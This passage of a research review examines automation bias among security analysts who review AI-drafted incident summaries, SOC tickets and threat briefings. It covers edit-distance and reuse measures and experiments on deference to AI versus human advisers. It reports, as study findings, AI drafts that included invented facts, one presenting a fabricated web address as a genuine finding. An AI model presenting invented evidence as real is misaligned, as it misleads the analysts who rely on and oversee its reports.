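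Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.87 per cent. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched in about 30 per cent of cases where their own answer was wrong and about 28 per cent where it was right. They followed good and bad advice about equally often, which suggests that the high self-reliance mostly reflects a general reluctance to switch. The researchers instead took it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

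Another group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and its rates were about 39 and 31 per cent. This looks more like real discrimination, although the evidence that explanations raised the first rate was borderline (p = 0.05). Participants working alone were right only about 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, so these percentages don't show how often threat analysts would defer to an AI. The measures would apply to any judgment that an analyst can record before reading the draft.

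A single score that combines cases of correct and incorrect advice can hide this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was correct. When most advice is correct, a general increase in compliance will raise such a score even if nobody gets better at spotting errors.

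Where the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the hospital's analyst first estimates a 50 per cent chance that Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions, reads a draft that gives 90 per cent, and settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the draft, and 1 means that she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined if her first estimate matches the draft's. Since 0.5 could be sensible for a sound draft and harmful for a flawed one, researchers should calculate the weight separately for each kind; if the two weights are equal, the analyst is not telling sound drafts from flawed ones.

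All of these before-and-after measures change the task. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked people to decide before they saw the advice, but an analyst who reviews an AI draft normally reads the draft first. If forming her own view first protects her from anchoring, such experiments will underestimate automation bias in ordinary review. An unaided comparison group avoids this problem because the analysts who get drafts can read them in the usual way.

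### What edits and review time can indicate

Teams can also measure edit distance and draft reuse without seeding any errors. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it among the common measures in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. Edit distance shows how much an analyst changed, but a small change can matter more than a large one. Inserting "not" into "Patching the gateway will close the route the attackers used" corrects the most dangerous sentence in the hospital draft. An analyst could also rewrite half the draft for style and leave the false attribution in place. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* raises the same objection to text-similarity scores, which give one figure for a whole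 document and do not identify the content that changed. Draft reuse, which researchers have measured in a working SOC, has this limit too.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 960 AI-drafted notes of visits to doctors. The median share of words changed was 9.0 per cent, but averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. The doctor who changed 1.9 per cent may have been careless, or may have had better drafts or less interest in style. To find out, researchers would have to give all the doctors the same notes, some with known errors. Doctors also have an advantage over the hospital's analyst because they were present at the visit the note describes.

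Review time is most informative when it is very short. If an analyst approves the Tin Lantern draft after 90 seconds and had not already read Corvane's report, she cannot have checked the report through to the appendix. If she had read it that morning, a quick approval could be justified. A long review proves little, because she may have spent an hour on the wording or left the document open over lunch. A log of which sources she opened and how far she read would be better evidence of checking, though it wouldn't show whether she understood them.

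### Why omissions are harder to score

To score a seeded false statement, a researcher checks the final briefing to see whether the analyst kept, corrected or deleted it. Omissions are harder to score because there is no sentence to check. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify, because they have to recognise what is absent. The researcher must also decide what the draft should have included, since any briefing leaves out most of what its sources contain. Omitting the stolen password is clearly an error, because the password changes what the head of IT should do. Experts might disagree about whether omitting the forum sale is an error if the draft had already expressed low confidence in the attribution.

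One method is to take a draft that experts consider complete, remove a single fact that affects the recommendation, such as a stolen password, and check whether the final briefing includes that fact in any wording. The study also needs a group of analysts who write from the sources without an AI draft. If half of them also leave out the stolen password, the draft can account for only part of the omissions among the analysts who reviewed it.

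False rejections are even harder to define. An analyst who adds three unnecessary facts to a complete draft has not rejected it, but she has made the briefing longer and perhaps made its main point harder to find. Researchers have to decide before the test whether such additions count as mistakes, because the d′ they calculate for omissions will depend on this decision.

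## What do analysts keep, change and reject in AI drafts?

Two studies have recorded what security analysts do with AI drafts about real cases. At Google, analysts changed a median of 27 per cent of the text when they edited short incident summaries. In a university's SOC, analysts kept nearly all the wording of most drafts but changed the verdict in a third of them. Neither study was designed to observe threat intelligence analysts, and neither planted errors in the drafts or counted the mistakes that remained in the finished documents. The studies are therefore much less useful for judging what analysts miss than for describing how they edit.

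### Fifty incidents at Google

When an investigation at Google ends, an analyst condenses the record into a short summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write that summary or help with it. Eighteen Google security analysts took part between July and December 2024, and 12 had more than ten years' experience. The researchers selected 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, summarised each incident from its ticket, the running record of the investigation.

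Fifteen analysts first compared AI summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time. They saw each pair as A and B in random order, chose the better summary and gave a reason. Next, 15 analysts, nearly all the same people, each wrote up to ten summaries, half from scratch and half by editing an AI draft. Thirteen then answered a survey about the experience. Finally, two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier steps compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries.

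In the opening comparisons, before anyone edited the drafts, analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 cases, or 61 per cent. They mentioned a factual problem in the AI summary in 42 per cent of comparisons and a missing detail in 35 per cent. One AI summary gave an incident's internal code name as the name of the malware. Another included a claim, not recorded in the ticket, that a project's owner was working to improve security. A third left out the finding that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key, much as the hospital draft left out the stolen password. The model did worst on malware incidents, where analysts preferred the human summary in 79 per cent of comparisons. They were about evenly split on phishing and cryptocurrency mining.

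The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. It specified two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words, and analysts complained that technical details were missing. The human summaries were also an imperfect standard. Analysts found factual errors in only 4 per cent of them, but in 41 per cent of comparisons they said the AI summary included relevant details, many of which the human one lacked. One participant complained about "hallucinations" in a human summary, apparently mistaking it for the model's work.

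### What the Google analysts changed

The analysts edited 75 AI drafts. The median change was 27 per cent, measured as edit distance divided by the length of the draft. One draft in four changed by less than 1 per cent. The median length fell only from 349 characters to 345, because analysts added facts as well as cutting padding.

In one edit the paper reproduces, the draft described an "intrusion attempt" on a cloud project and the deletion of the affected machine. The analyst wrote instead that the machine had been running malware called Wannacrypt and that the attacker had probably entered through an administrator account with a weak password. The draft was vague where a reader would most want detail, which the analyst could add from the ticket.

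After each edit, analysts rated how much they had needed to correct and add. They reported at least a little factual correction in 44 of the 75 drafts (59 per cent) and at least a little added detail in 54 (72 per cent). In 33 drafts, the factual correction was more than "a little". These ratings cover only the errors that analysts noticed, so someone who missed the wrong malware name would have reported that the draft needed no factual correction.

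The opening comparisons and the editing task used the same 50 incidents, so researchers could in principle check whether an error that one analyst had pointed out survived another analyst's edit. Kramer and colleagues compared only the overall rates. Analysts mentioned factual problems in 42 per cent of the comparisons, and editors reported more than minor factual correction in 44 per cent of the drafts. The similarity is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that editors noticed far fewer errors than people comparing a draft with an alternative. But the two groups answered different questions, and they could have found different errors at similar rates.

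Some analysts either used a draft or threw it away. One deleted a draft that was far too wordy and wrote their own, and another replaced a draft completely because it lacked key information. A third would use a summary if it read much like what they would have written, and would otherwise start from scratch. This approach saves effort when a draft is obviously poor, but it is unlikely to catch the error in the Tin Lantern draft, which reads like competent work but is wrong about what its source supports.

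Analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit a draft and 310 to write a summary from scratch, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.208). Both times include reading about the incident, which the researchers could not separate from writing. Analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. One explained that checking for invented facts could make fixing a draft slower than writing a new summary. In the survey, seven of the 13 participants preferred to start from an AI draft and five preferred to write without one. One participant valued writing as a way to check the investigation.

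### Why the 77 per cent preference is hard to interpret

In the final comparison, the two new analysts each compared all 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 judgments (77 per cent) and the original in 17, and saw no difference in the other 17. This is the study's strongest result in favour of AI drafts, though it is also the hardest to attribute to them.

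Some of the improvement could come from the conditions in which the summaries were written. Analysts wrote the originals on ordinary working days in 2022 and 2023, when they may have been short of time. The analysts who edited the drafts were taking part in a study and had just read instructions on what a good summary contains. Participants also wrote 67 summaries from a blank page under the same conditions, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not give those to the raters.

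The edited drafts were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals. The raters may have liked the extra detail, or recognised the model's style. Kramer and colleagues describe random ordering for the opening comparisons, but for this last one they mention neither random ordering nor any attempt to hide which summary began as an AI draft. The raters also gave an overall preference and did not count errors. The result makes it plausible that experienced analysts can turn mediocre drafts into good summaries, but it can't show whether those summaries were more accurate than the same analysts' unaided work.

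### A university SOC and its 108 tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines AI drafts in live work. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI system called the Companion. When an analyst gives it an alert, the Companion searches the university's logs and device records, looks up suspicious addresses in outside threat intelligence services, and drafts a report with an assessment, a recommendation and supporting evidence. The Companion can read these systems but not change them. The analyst then files a closing report and takes responsibility for it.

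The researchers compared drafts with closing reports for 108 tickets from the end of April to the end of July 2026, excluding their own tickets. Six analysts had used the Companion on these tickets, and three of them accounted for 100 of the 108. Most of the SOC's analysts were students who worked there part-time. Managers gave Companion access only to people they considered more experienced, all of whom had worked in the SOC for at least six months.

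To calculate draft reuse, the researchers removed formatting and differences in capital letters, then applied the "token set ratio" function from RapidFuzz, an open-source programming library. The function reduces each text to its distinct words and measures how closely the two sets match. It ignores word order, and the score is 100 per cent if every word of the shorter text also appears in the longer one, whatever else the longer text contains.

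The score is therefore a weak test of whether the analyst kept the draft's meaning. If the hospital analyst reversed the draft's advice on patching by inserting "not", reuse would still be 100 per cent, because every word of the draft would remain. She could also delete a whole paragraph and still score 100 per cent, as long as she added no new words.

At the other end of the scale, a report that an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50 per cent. Both texts concern the same incident, so they share addresses, machine names and the name of the detection rule, as well as ordinary words such as "the" and "was". The way the function works sets a minimum:

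score ≥ 2s ÷ (s + t)

The minimum reuse score is 2s ÷ (s + t), where s is the combined length of the shared words and t is the combined length of all the distinct words in either text. If the shared words make up a third of that total, the minimum is 2 × ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + 1), or 50 per cent. In the ten tickets where analysts used none of the draft's prose, the median score was 51.3 per cent. A score of 50 therefore usually means that the analyst wrote a new report, not that half the draft survived.

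### Mostly kept whole or written again

Median reuse across the 108 tickets was 96.7 per cent, and the mean was 85.5. The gap arises because the scores fall mainly into two groups. Fifty-nine tickets scored at least 95 per cent, 28 scored below 75, and 21 fell in between. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts seldom edit drafts and instead make a nearly binary choice about whether to use them.

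The researchers also classified each pair of documents by hand, and the results were less clear-cut. Analysts used 35 drafts word for word, 63 in part and ten not at all. The largest group among the 63 was 20 drafts that analysts kept almost entirely, except that they dropped or changed the recommendation. They softened the verdict in eight, trimmed eight, condensed seven, rewrote seven, reframed six, extended four and only tidied up three. Two researchers classified 78 of the 108 tickets independently and agreed on more than 99 per cent of the individual decisions, so careless classification is unlikely to explain the difference.

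"Near all-or-nothing" is a fair description of what happened to the prose, but not of what happened to the judgments. Even for the prose, the reuse score exaggerates the pattern because it ignores most deletions. At Google, where the measure counted deletions, half the drafts changed by 27 per cent or more, and only a quarter were almost unchanged. The pattern may therefore depend on the task. A closing report on a routine alert follows a fixed form, so an analyst has little reason to change the wording of a draft that gets the form right.

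Analysts also rarely asked the Companion to improve a draft. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent no message after the opening request. On the other 17, they asked for raw evidence, pointed out a missed step or requested a different format. They discarded the draft's text on 24 per cent of those 17 tickets, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. Perhaps they intervened mainly when a draft was already poor.

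### Keeping the text but changing the verdict

Banstola and colleagues counted reuse of the draft's text separately from acceptance of its conclusions, because reuse does not show whether an analyst accepted them. Analysts kept some of the draft's text in the closing report on 98 tickets (91 per cent), its verdict on 72 (67 per cent) and its recommendation on 74 (69 per cent). Median reuse was 94.2 per cent when they struck out the recommendation and 97.2 per cent when they kept it, so monitoring reuse alone would hardly have revealed that they disagreed with the draft.

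The published counts also imply how analysts changed each kind of verdict, although a few of the entries below come from subtraction.

| Verdict in the draft | Drafts | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Recommendation struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

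Analysts accepted the verdict on all 38 tickets that the drafts called benign, and those drafts recommended no action, so there was nothing to strike out. On the other 70 tickets, where the draft suggested that something might be wrong, analysts kept the verdict in 34 cases (49 per cent) and the recommendation in 36 (51 per cent).

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. Local knowledge explains much of this pattern. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign concerned the same kind of alert, about a Cloudflare service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use the service to control machines they have broken into, but students also use it for their own projects. The analysts knew that such traffic was common on a university network, but the Companion had no tool that could provide this information.

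In seven cases the draft called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the Companion. The alert mentioned known malware as background, and the draft treated it as if it had been found on the university's machine. The other six were matters of judgment. In four of them, traffic that resembled an attack came from a well-known cloud provider, and the firewall had already blocked it. The analysts gave the block more weight than the resemblance, unlike the Companion.

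On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the draft's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. This can be reasonable for a ticket, because its main purpose is to record a decision and the analyst may know something that settles the matter. But deleting uncertainty from a threat briefing would remove information the reader needs. The hospital's head of IT needs to know that the link to Tin Lantern is weak, and under Directive 203 explaining uncertainty is part of the product. Nobody has yet measured whether threat intelligence analysts carry this habit over from tickets to briefings.

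The split between text and verdict matches interviews by Thurner and colleagues, in which most SOC staff welcomed language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for core security decisions. The split is easy to make in a SOC ticket because the verdict and the recommendation are separate from the evidence, so an analyst can remove either in seconds. In the hospital briefing, however, an analyst who deleted only the recommendation would still have accepted the attribution to Tin Lantern.

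### What raised reuse

At first the Companion reported the results of its lookups as text. Analysts were reluctant to accept the results even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. On 28 May the researchers began attaching a screenshot of each page the Companion had consulted, as analysts already did in their own reports. Median reuse was 50.0 per cent before the change and 96.7 per cent after.

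However, only three tickets came before the change, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the size of the effect, and Banstola and colleagues present it as descriptive only. The pattern of use is somewhat better evidence. Analysts used the Companion on 1.4 per cent of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9 per cent in the last four. They also kept at least some of the screenshots on 90 per cent of the later tickets. But over the same months they grew used to the system, wrote their own instructions for it and received a new report layout, any of which could have increased use.

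A screenshot proves that a source displayed a certain result, but not that the result is relevant. In the malware mix-up, the Companion looked up the malware in VirusTotal, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but shown nothing about the university's machine. The hospital draft's citation of Corvane has the same fault.

Layout seems to have mattered too. Median reuse was 69.8 per cent for drafts that followed the Companion's original instructions, 94.2 per cent for those that followed a revised version, and 98.2 per cent for those that followed analysts' own instructions. The revised version changed the report's layout but not the Companion's reasoning or tools. The researchers did not assign instructions at random, so other differences between the tickets may have contributed. Even so, these figures are a reason not to treat reuse as a measure of quality, since it can apparently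 rise a lot when a draft merely looks more like what the analyst would have written.

### Do these observations ease the worry about overtrust?

Banstola and colleagues acknowledge the concern that SOC analysts may trust AI too much and stop checking it, but write that their observations "seem to alleviate this concern". They note that analysts were suspicious of the drafts until they could see the evidence, changed conclusions they disagreed with, and caught several errors.

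The most interesting error an analyst caught was a fabricated web address. The alert concerned a pattern of addresses that the Cloudflare service produces, and the Companion's draft named a specific address that fitted the pattern. That address appeared neither in the alert nor in anything the Companion's tools had returned, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the address had come from. The researchers say this shows that analysts stayed vigilant.

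One analyst caught one fabrication, but to estimate how vigilant the group was, we would need to know how many fabrications the 108 drafts contained. Analysts caught all of them if this was the only one, but only a tenth if there were ten. In the closing report, an error that nobody noticed would look the same as a sound statement that an analyst had kept. Researchers could answer part of the question by checking each statement in every draft against the Companion's logs, which preserve every result its tools returned. The codebook has a category for evidence that the tools never returned, but the paper does not describe such a line-by-line check. Even a complete check would miss cases where the Companion misread sound evidence or didn't run a search that it should have.

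The changed verdicts are better evidence, and they rule out the worst case, in which analysts approve everything unread. They are least reassuring about a SOC's gravest error, closing a real attack as benign, because analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but the record would look the same if analysts never questioned a benign verdict. The only way to tell would be for someone else to investigate those tickets again. Banstola and colleagues say that their analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

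The circumstances also favoured careful review. Managers had let only experienced analysts use the Companion, partly so that fewer errors would slip through. Those analysts chose which alerts to give it and could have avoided the ones they expected it to handle badly. They were also using an experimental tool at their own risk, and the researchers wonder whether trust would change if management officially approved it. A junior analyst who must use an approved tool on every ticket would have none of these protections. Near the end of the study, one of the main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This reliance may be entirely appropriate, but it shows that a voluntary aid can quickly become routine.

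The time savings also don't show how much checking took place. The three main users had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes between loading a ticket and closing it, including interruptions. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved the analysts 30 to 50 per cent of their time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, because nobody had timed it. The slowest of the three had estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes without the Companion and a complex one 20 to 30. One analyst said the time saved on procedure allowed deeper analysis, but the timings alone can't show whether analysts did this or just read the evidence more quickly.

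The people who built the Companion also evaluated it, although they drew on ticket records and system logs as well as their own impressions. Their study gives good reason to think that analysts can reuse drafts heavily and still exercise independent judgment. It does not show that analysts caught the Companion's errors at an acceptable rate, which is the evidence needed to ease concern about automation bias.

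### When the analyst writes first

Both studies gave analysts a finished draft, but analysts can also write something first and then use a language model. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered and could use the model however they liked, as long as they did not enter confidential data. The model had no access to the internet or the company's systems.

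The most common use, at 31 per cent of queries, was to understand or write computer commands. Another 22 per cent concerned writing and editing text. Typical requests were "make this better" and "rephrase", and analysts sometimes then asked for a shorter version. In many of these cases the analyst had presumably already decided what to say, which reduces the risk of anchoring on the model's conclusion. The edited text still needs review, because a model can change the analyst's judgment while improving the style, for example by replacing "may have" with "has".

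Only about 4 per cent of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts wanted evidence and context but made the decisions themselves. This is consistent with the university SOC, where analysts kept the Companion's evidence more readily than its conclusions. But analysts could receive a verdict without asking for one. When they asked what a command did, the model's answer often included the command's likely purpose, suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. The researchers classified the questions but did not record what analysts did with the answers, so the 4 per cent figure does not show how often the model's judgments influenced them.

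The sample was also uneven. One analyst sent roughly 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users, although the ranking of the main tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users. Thirteen analysts stopped after a month or two. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one left after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Others carried on after meeting errors. *AI cybersecurity study*, from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that worked on the research, describes a planned follow-up that will compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts. Those accounts might show what analysts did with the model's text outside the chat window.

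### How much of this applies to threat briefings

Like the hospital's analyst, the Google participants summarised incidents from somebody else's record, but that record contained everything they needed, and a summary ran to about three sentences. Analysts in the university SOC could repeat a doubtful lookup themselves. The hospital's analyst has to judge a longer text against sources that may be incomplete or wrong, and she can't inspect the clinics' machines. Checking a draft takes her more effort, which gives her more reason to accept it as it stands or throw it away.

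Drafts of briefings may also need heavier correction, because more of their content concerns who carried out an attack. In tests by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini's explanations of how incidents had happened averaged 4.63 out of five for accuracy and 4.42 for attribution to sources, while its profiles of attackers averaged 3.66 and 2.97. Expert reviewers repeatedly described the drafts as sparse. For example, the model gave only a single phrase about the connections of a hacking group called WIRTE, but the experts wanted the group's history, usual targets and methods. These comments come from threat intelligence experts who were asked to assess drafts, so they don't show what an analyst with a deadline would add.

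No study found so far contains a log of analysts' edits to threat briefings, which would show what they keep, change and reject. The questionnaire in *A SoK for SoCs* collects practitioners' opinions about concerns such as inaccurate results. The most promising source of data is probably the Threat Research Agent in Chen and colleagues' division, which continuously captures experts' feedback on its drafts to improve later ones. The researchers' benchmark scores the models' output and doesn't measure what analysts do with it. But if the division has kept the drafts, corrections and published reports together, it already has much of the material needed to study analysts' edits.

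## Do people defer more to AI than to a human expert on security questions?

People don't consistently defer more to AI than to human experts on security questions. In one experiment, students disagreed more often with advice about software flaws when they thought it came from an algorithm. In another, members of the public followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in testing. Among future army officers, it made no detectable difference whether the adviser was human. The results conflict partly because researchers measured different things. Some of the headline figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. None of the participants was reviewing a draft briefing.

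### Students and an algorithm called HackHunter

The experiment closest to threat intelligence is in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-seven master's students in computer science each read eight shortened advisories from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warns organisations about software flaws. They rated the likelihood that attackers would exploit each flaw as medium or high. The hospital analyst's work on the gateway began with a document similar to these advisories.

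Each advisory came with a recommended rating, which the researchers attributed either to "A. Milliband", a senior human analyst with over 15 years' experience, or to "HackHunter", an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. In half the cases, they reversed the NCSC's own rating to make the advice wrong.

The AI label multiplied the odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) by about 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.8. These figures are converted from the published regression coefficients. For example, if students disagreed with a third of the human's recommendations, they would disagree with about half of the algorithm's.

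Students showed little ability to tell bad advice from sound advice. Their odds of disagreeing were only 1.4 times as high when the rating had been reversed, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.071). They were therefore probably more sceptical of HackHunter's advice whether or not it was sound. In the terms used for analysts A and B, the AI label seems to have shifted the students' criterion without any sign of improving their sensitivity.

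The design may also have a flaw. In the published plan for the first of two sessions, the human always recommends a medium rating and the algorithm always recommends a high one. The researchers kept the NCSC's rating for correct advice and reversed it for wrong advice, so the human is wrong when the NCSC's rating was high, and the algorithm is wrong when it was medium. The plan's key also lists the opposite pairings, but none appears in that session's sequences, and van Gerwen and colleagues write that the second session used the same design. If they never used the opposite pairings, the students may have been disagreeing with high ratings rather than with the algorithm.

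The students also rated how biased each report and its recommendation seemed. On a five-point scale, the ratings for the two sources differed by 0.005 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.14), and a formal equivalence test gave the same result. Disagreeing with a recommendation raised its bias rating by 0.58 points, whichever source it came from. The researchers call their participants "algorithm neutral", but this describes only the bias ratings, because the students still rejected the algorithm's advice more often.

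Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study that found a similar effect of labels on trust. Participants were given short dilemmas, such as a suspicious email, with advice attributed to an AI system or a human cybersecurity adviser, and they trusted identical advice less when it was labelled as AI. The university doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so this is weak support. Outside security, Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions, so people don't always distrust an AI label.

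### Did security expertise make students trust the AI more?

The odds of disagreeing with a recommendation were about half as high for students with some security experience as for students without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.78). Experience with machine learning had no detectable effect.

The figure covers recommendations from both sources, so experienced students may have agreed more with Milliband as well as with HackHunter. It therefore doesn't show that expertise removes algorithm aversion. Van Gerwen and colleagues also found no significant difference in how experienced students responded to wrong recommendations. These students may just have been more willing to accept a plausible rating, which would be worrying in someone who reviews drafts.

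The evidence for the expertise effect is also weaker than it seems. The regression appears to treat the 456 answers as independent, although each of the 57 students gave eight. This is a bigger problem for the expertise result than for the label result, because every student saw both labels, but expertise varied only between students. The published figures for experience also conflict, with 60 per cent of students reported as having no security experience and 51 per cent as having some. Most of those with experience had gained it at university, not at work.

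Security professionals may defer to algorithms less than laypeople do. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments in which laypeople preferred advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person when they estimated something from a picture or forecast the popularity of songs. According to van Gerwen and colleagues, who discuss this research, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on their own specialised knowledge instead of following the algorithm.

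### Did a language model mislead students on hard tasks?

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reported an experiment that seems to show the opposite problem. People helped by a language model did better on routine security tasks, but on harder ones they "sometimes followed incorrect model suggestions". The original paper gives less support for the claim about harder tasks than for the one about routine tasks.

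*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) describes two exploratory focus groups of master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The six tasks ranged from spotting phishing emails to matching defences with threats. The groups were convenience samples, and the paper does not describe random assignment. The unaided group was also older, with an average age of 31 compared with 27.

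The largest reported gap was on a legitimate message that looked suspicious. It was recognised as safe by 18 per cent of the unaided students and 88 per cent of those with a model. The unaided group had 11 students, so 18 per cent is two people. The other group had ten, which cannot produce 88 per cent, so that figure probably means seven of the eight who answered. The students with a model also ranked passwords closer to the correct order than the unaided students did.

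On medium tasks, students with a model rated security policies more uniformly, which Pekaric and colleagues suggest may reflect clearer understanding. But people who consult similar models may give similar answers whether or not the answers are good, and the researchers also worry that models make people's judgments less diverse.

The results on hard tasks were mixed. Students with a model more often matched automated response systems to attacks that flood a service with traffic, which the researchers considered a good fit. However, they often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks that exploit unknown flaws, where it gives little protection. Both groups did well on two of the four hard single-choice questions. The group with a model answered one of the other two correctly and was inconsistent on the last.

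These results do not establish that the students' wrong answers came from what the models had told them. A student could have misunderstood or ignored good advice. The comparison is consistent with automation bias, but also with ordinary mistakes on difficult questions.

Pekaric and colleagues also link automation bias to low personal resilience, the ability to recover from stress. Their scale runs from 6 to 30, but scores among the ten students in the group with a model had a standard deviation of only 0.88. The "high" and "low" scorers probably differed little, so this finding is a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

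### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

A much larger experiment tested the effects of the adviser's label and of people's knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no recommendation and had to keep their first answer.

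The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that testing and training were still in progress. People changed their answers most often for the human when they were told testing was extensive, but more often for the AI when they were told it was incomplete. The same people could seem averse to AI or attracted to it, depending on how the researchers had described the adviser's competence.

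In one of the paper's regressions, AI advice raised the rate of changed answers by 4.5 percentage points, but this is not evidence that people preferred AI to human advice. The regression compares AI advice with everything else, including the rounds without advice, when nobody could change an answer. Overall, people who received advice changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds. If this rate had been identical for human and AI advisers, including the rounds without advice would still have produced a gap of about 4.6 points.

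Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In the paper's best-known result, people with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that complete beginners avoid AI, people with slight knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable know when to use it.

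Like the switch fraction, the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. In this experiment, a random half of the advice was wrong. A separate analysis gives some support for the researchers' reading. Among people who had done badly during practice, the rate of accurate use of AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased.

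Evidence about the most knowledgeable people is also sparse. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Threat analysts who work with language models every day would probably score near the top of the index, where the estimate depends on relatively few people.

Skill at the task had a clearer effect. In five practice rounds with feedback, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right went on to change their answers in response to AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. When the advice came from a well-tested human, people changed their answers about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice. Competence seems to have made people more resistant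 to AI but not to a human expert, which fits the account of forecasters who relied on their own knowledge.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior military staff who identify aircraft. This may be true for a simple visual task anyone can learn in a few minutes. It is much less plausible for judging Corvane's evidence about Tin Lantern, which requires knowledge of malware, criminal markets and the reporting habits of security firms.

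### Future officers on the same task

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets are closer to national security staff than the general public is, but they are officers in training, not intelligence analysts.

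Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a difference that chance could explain. The adviser's testing mattered more: the rate was 8.5 per cent when it was extensive and 4.6 per cent when it was incomplete. For the comparison group, the rates were 12.1 per cent for AI and 11.1 per cent for humans, again without a significant difference. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.)

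The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often than the comparison group. For the easier rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores. AI background did not predict errors in this analysis, but the researchers tested only whether errors rose or fell steadily with it, so they could have missed a curved relationship.

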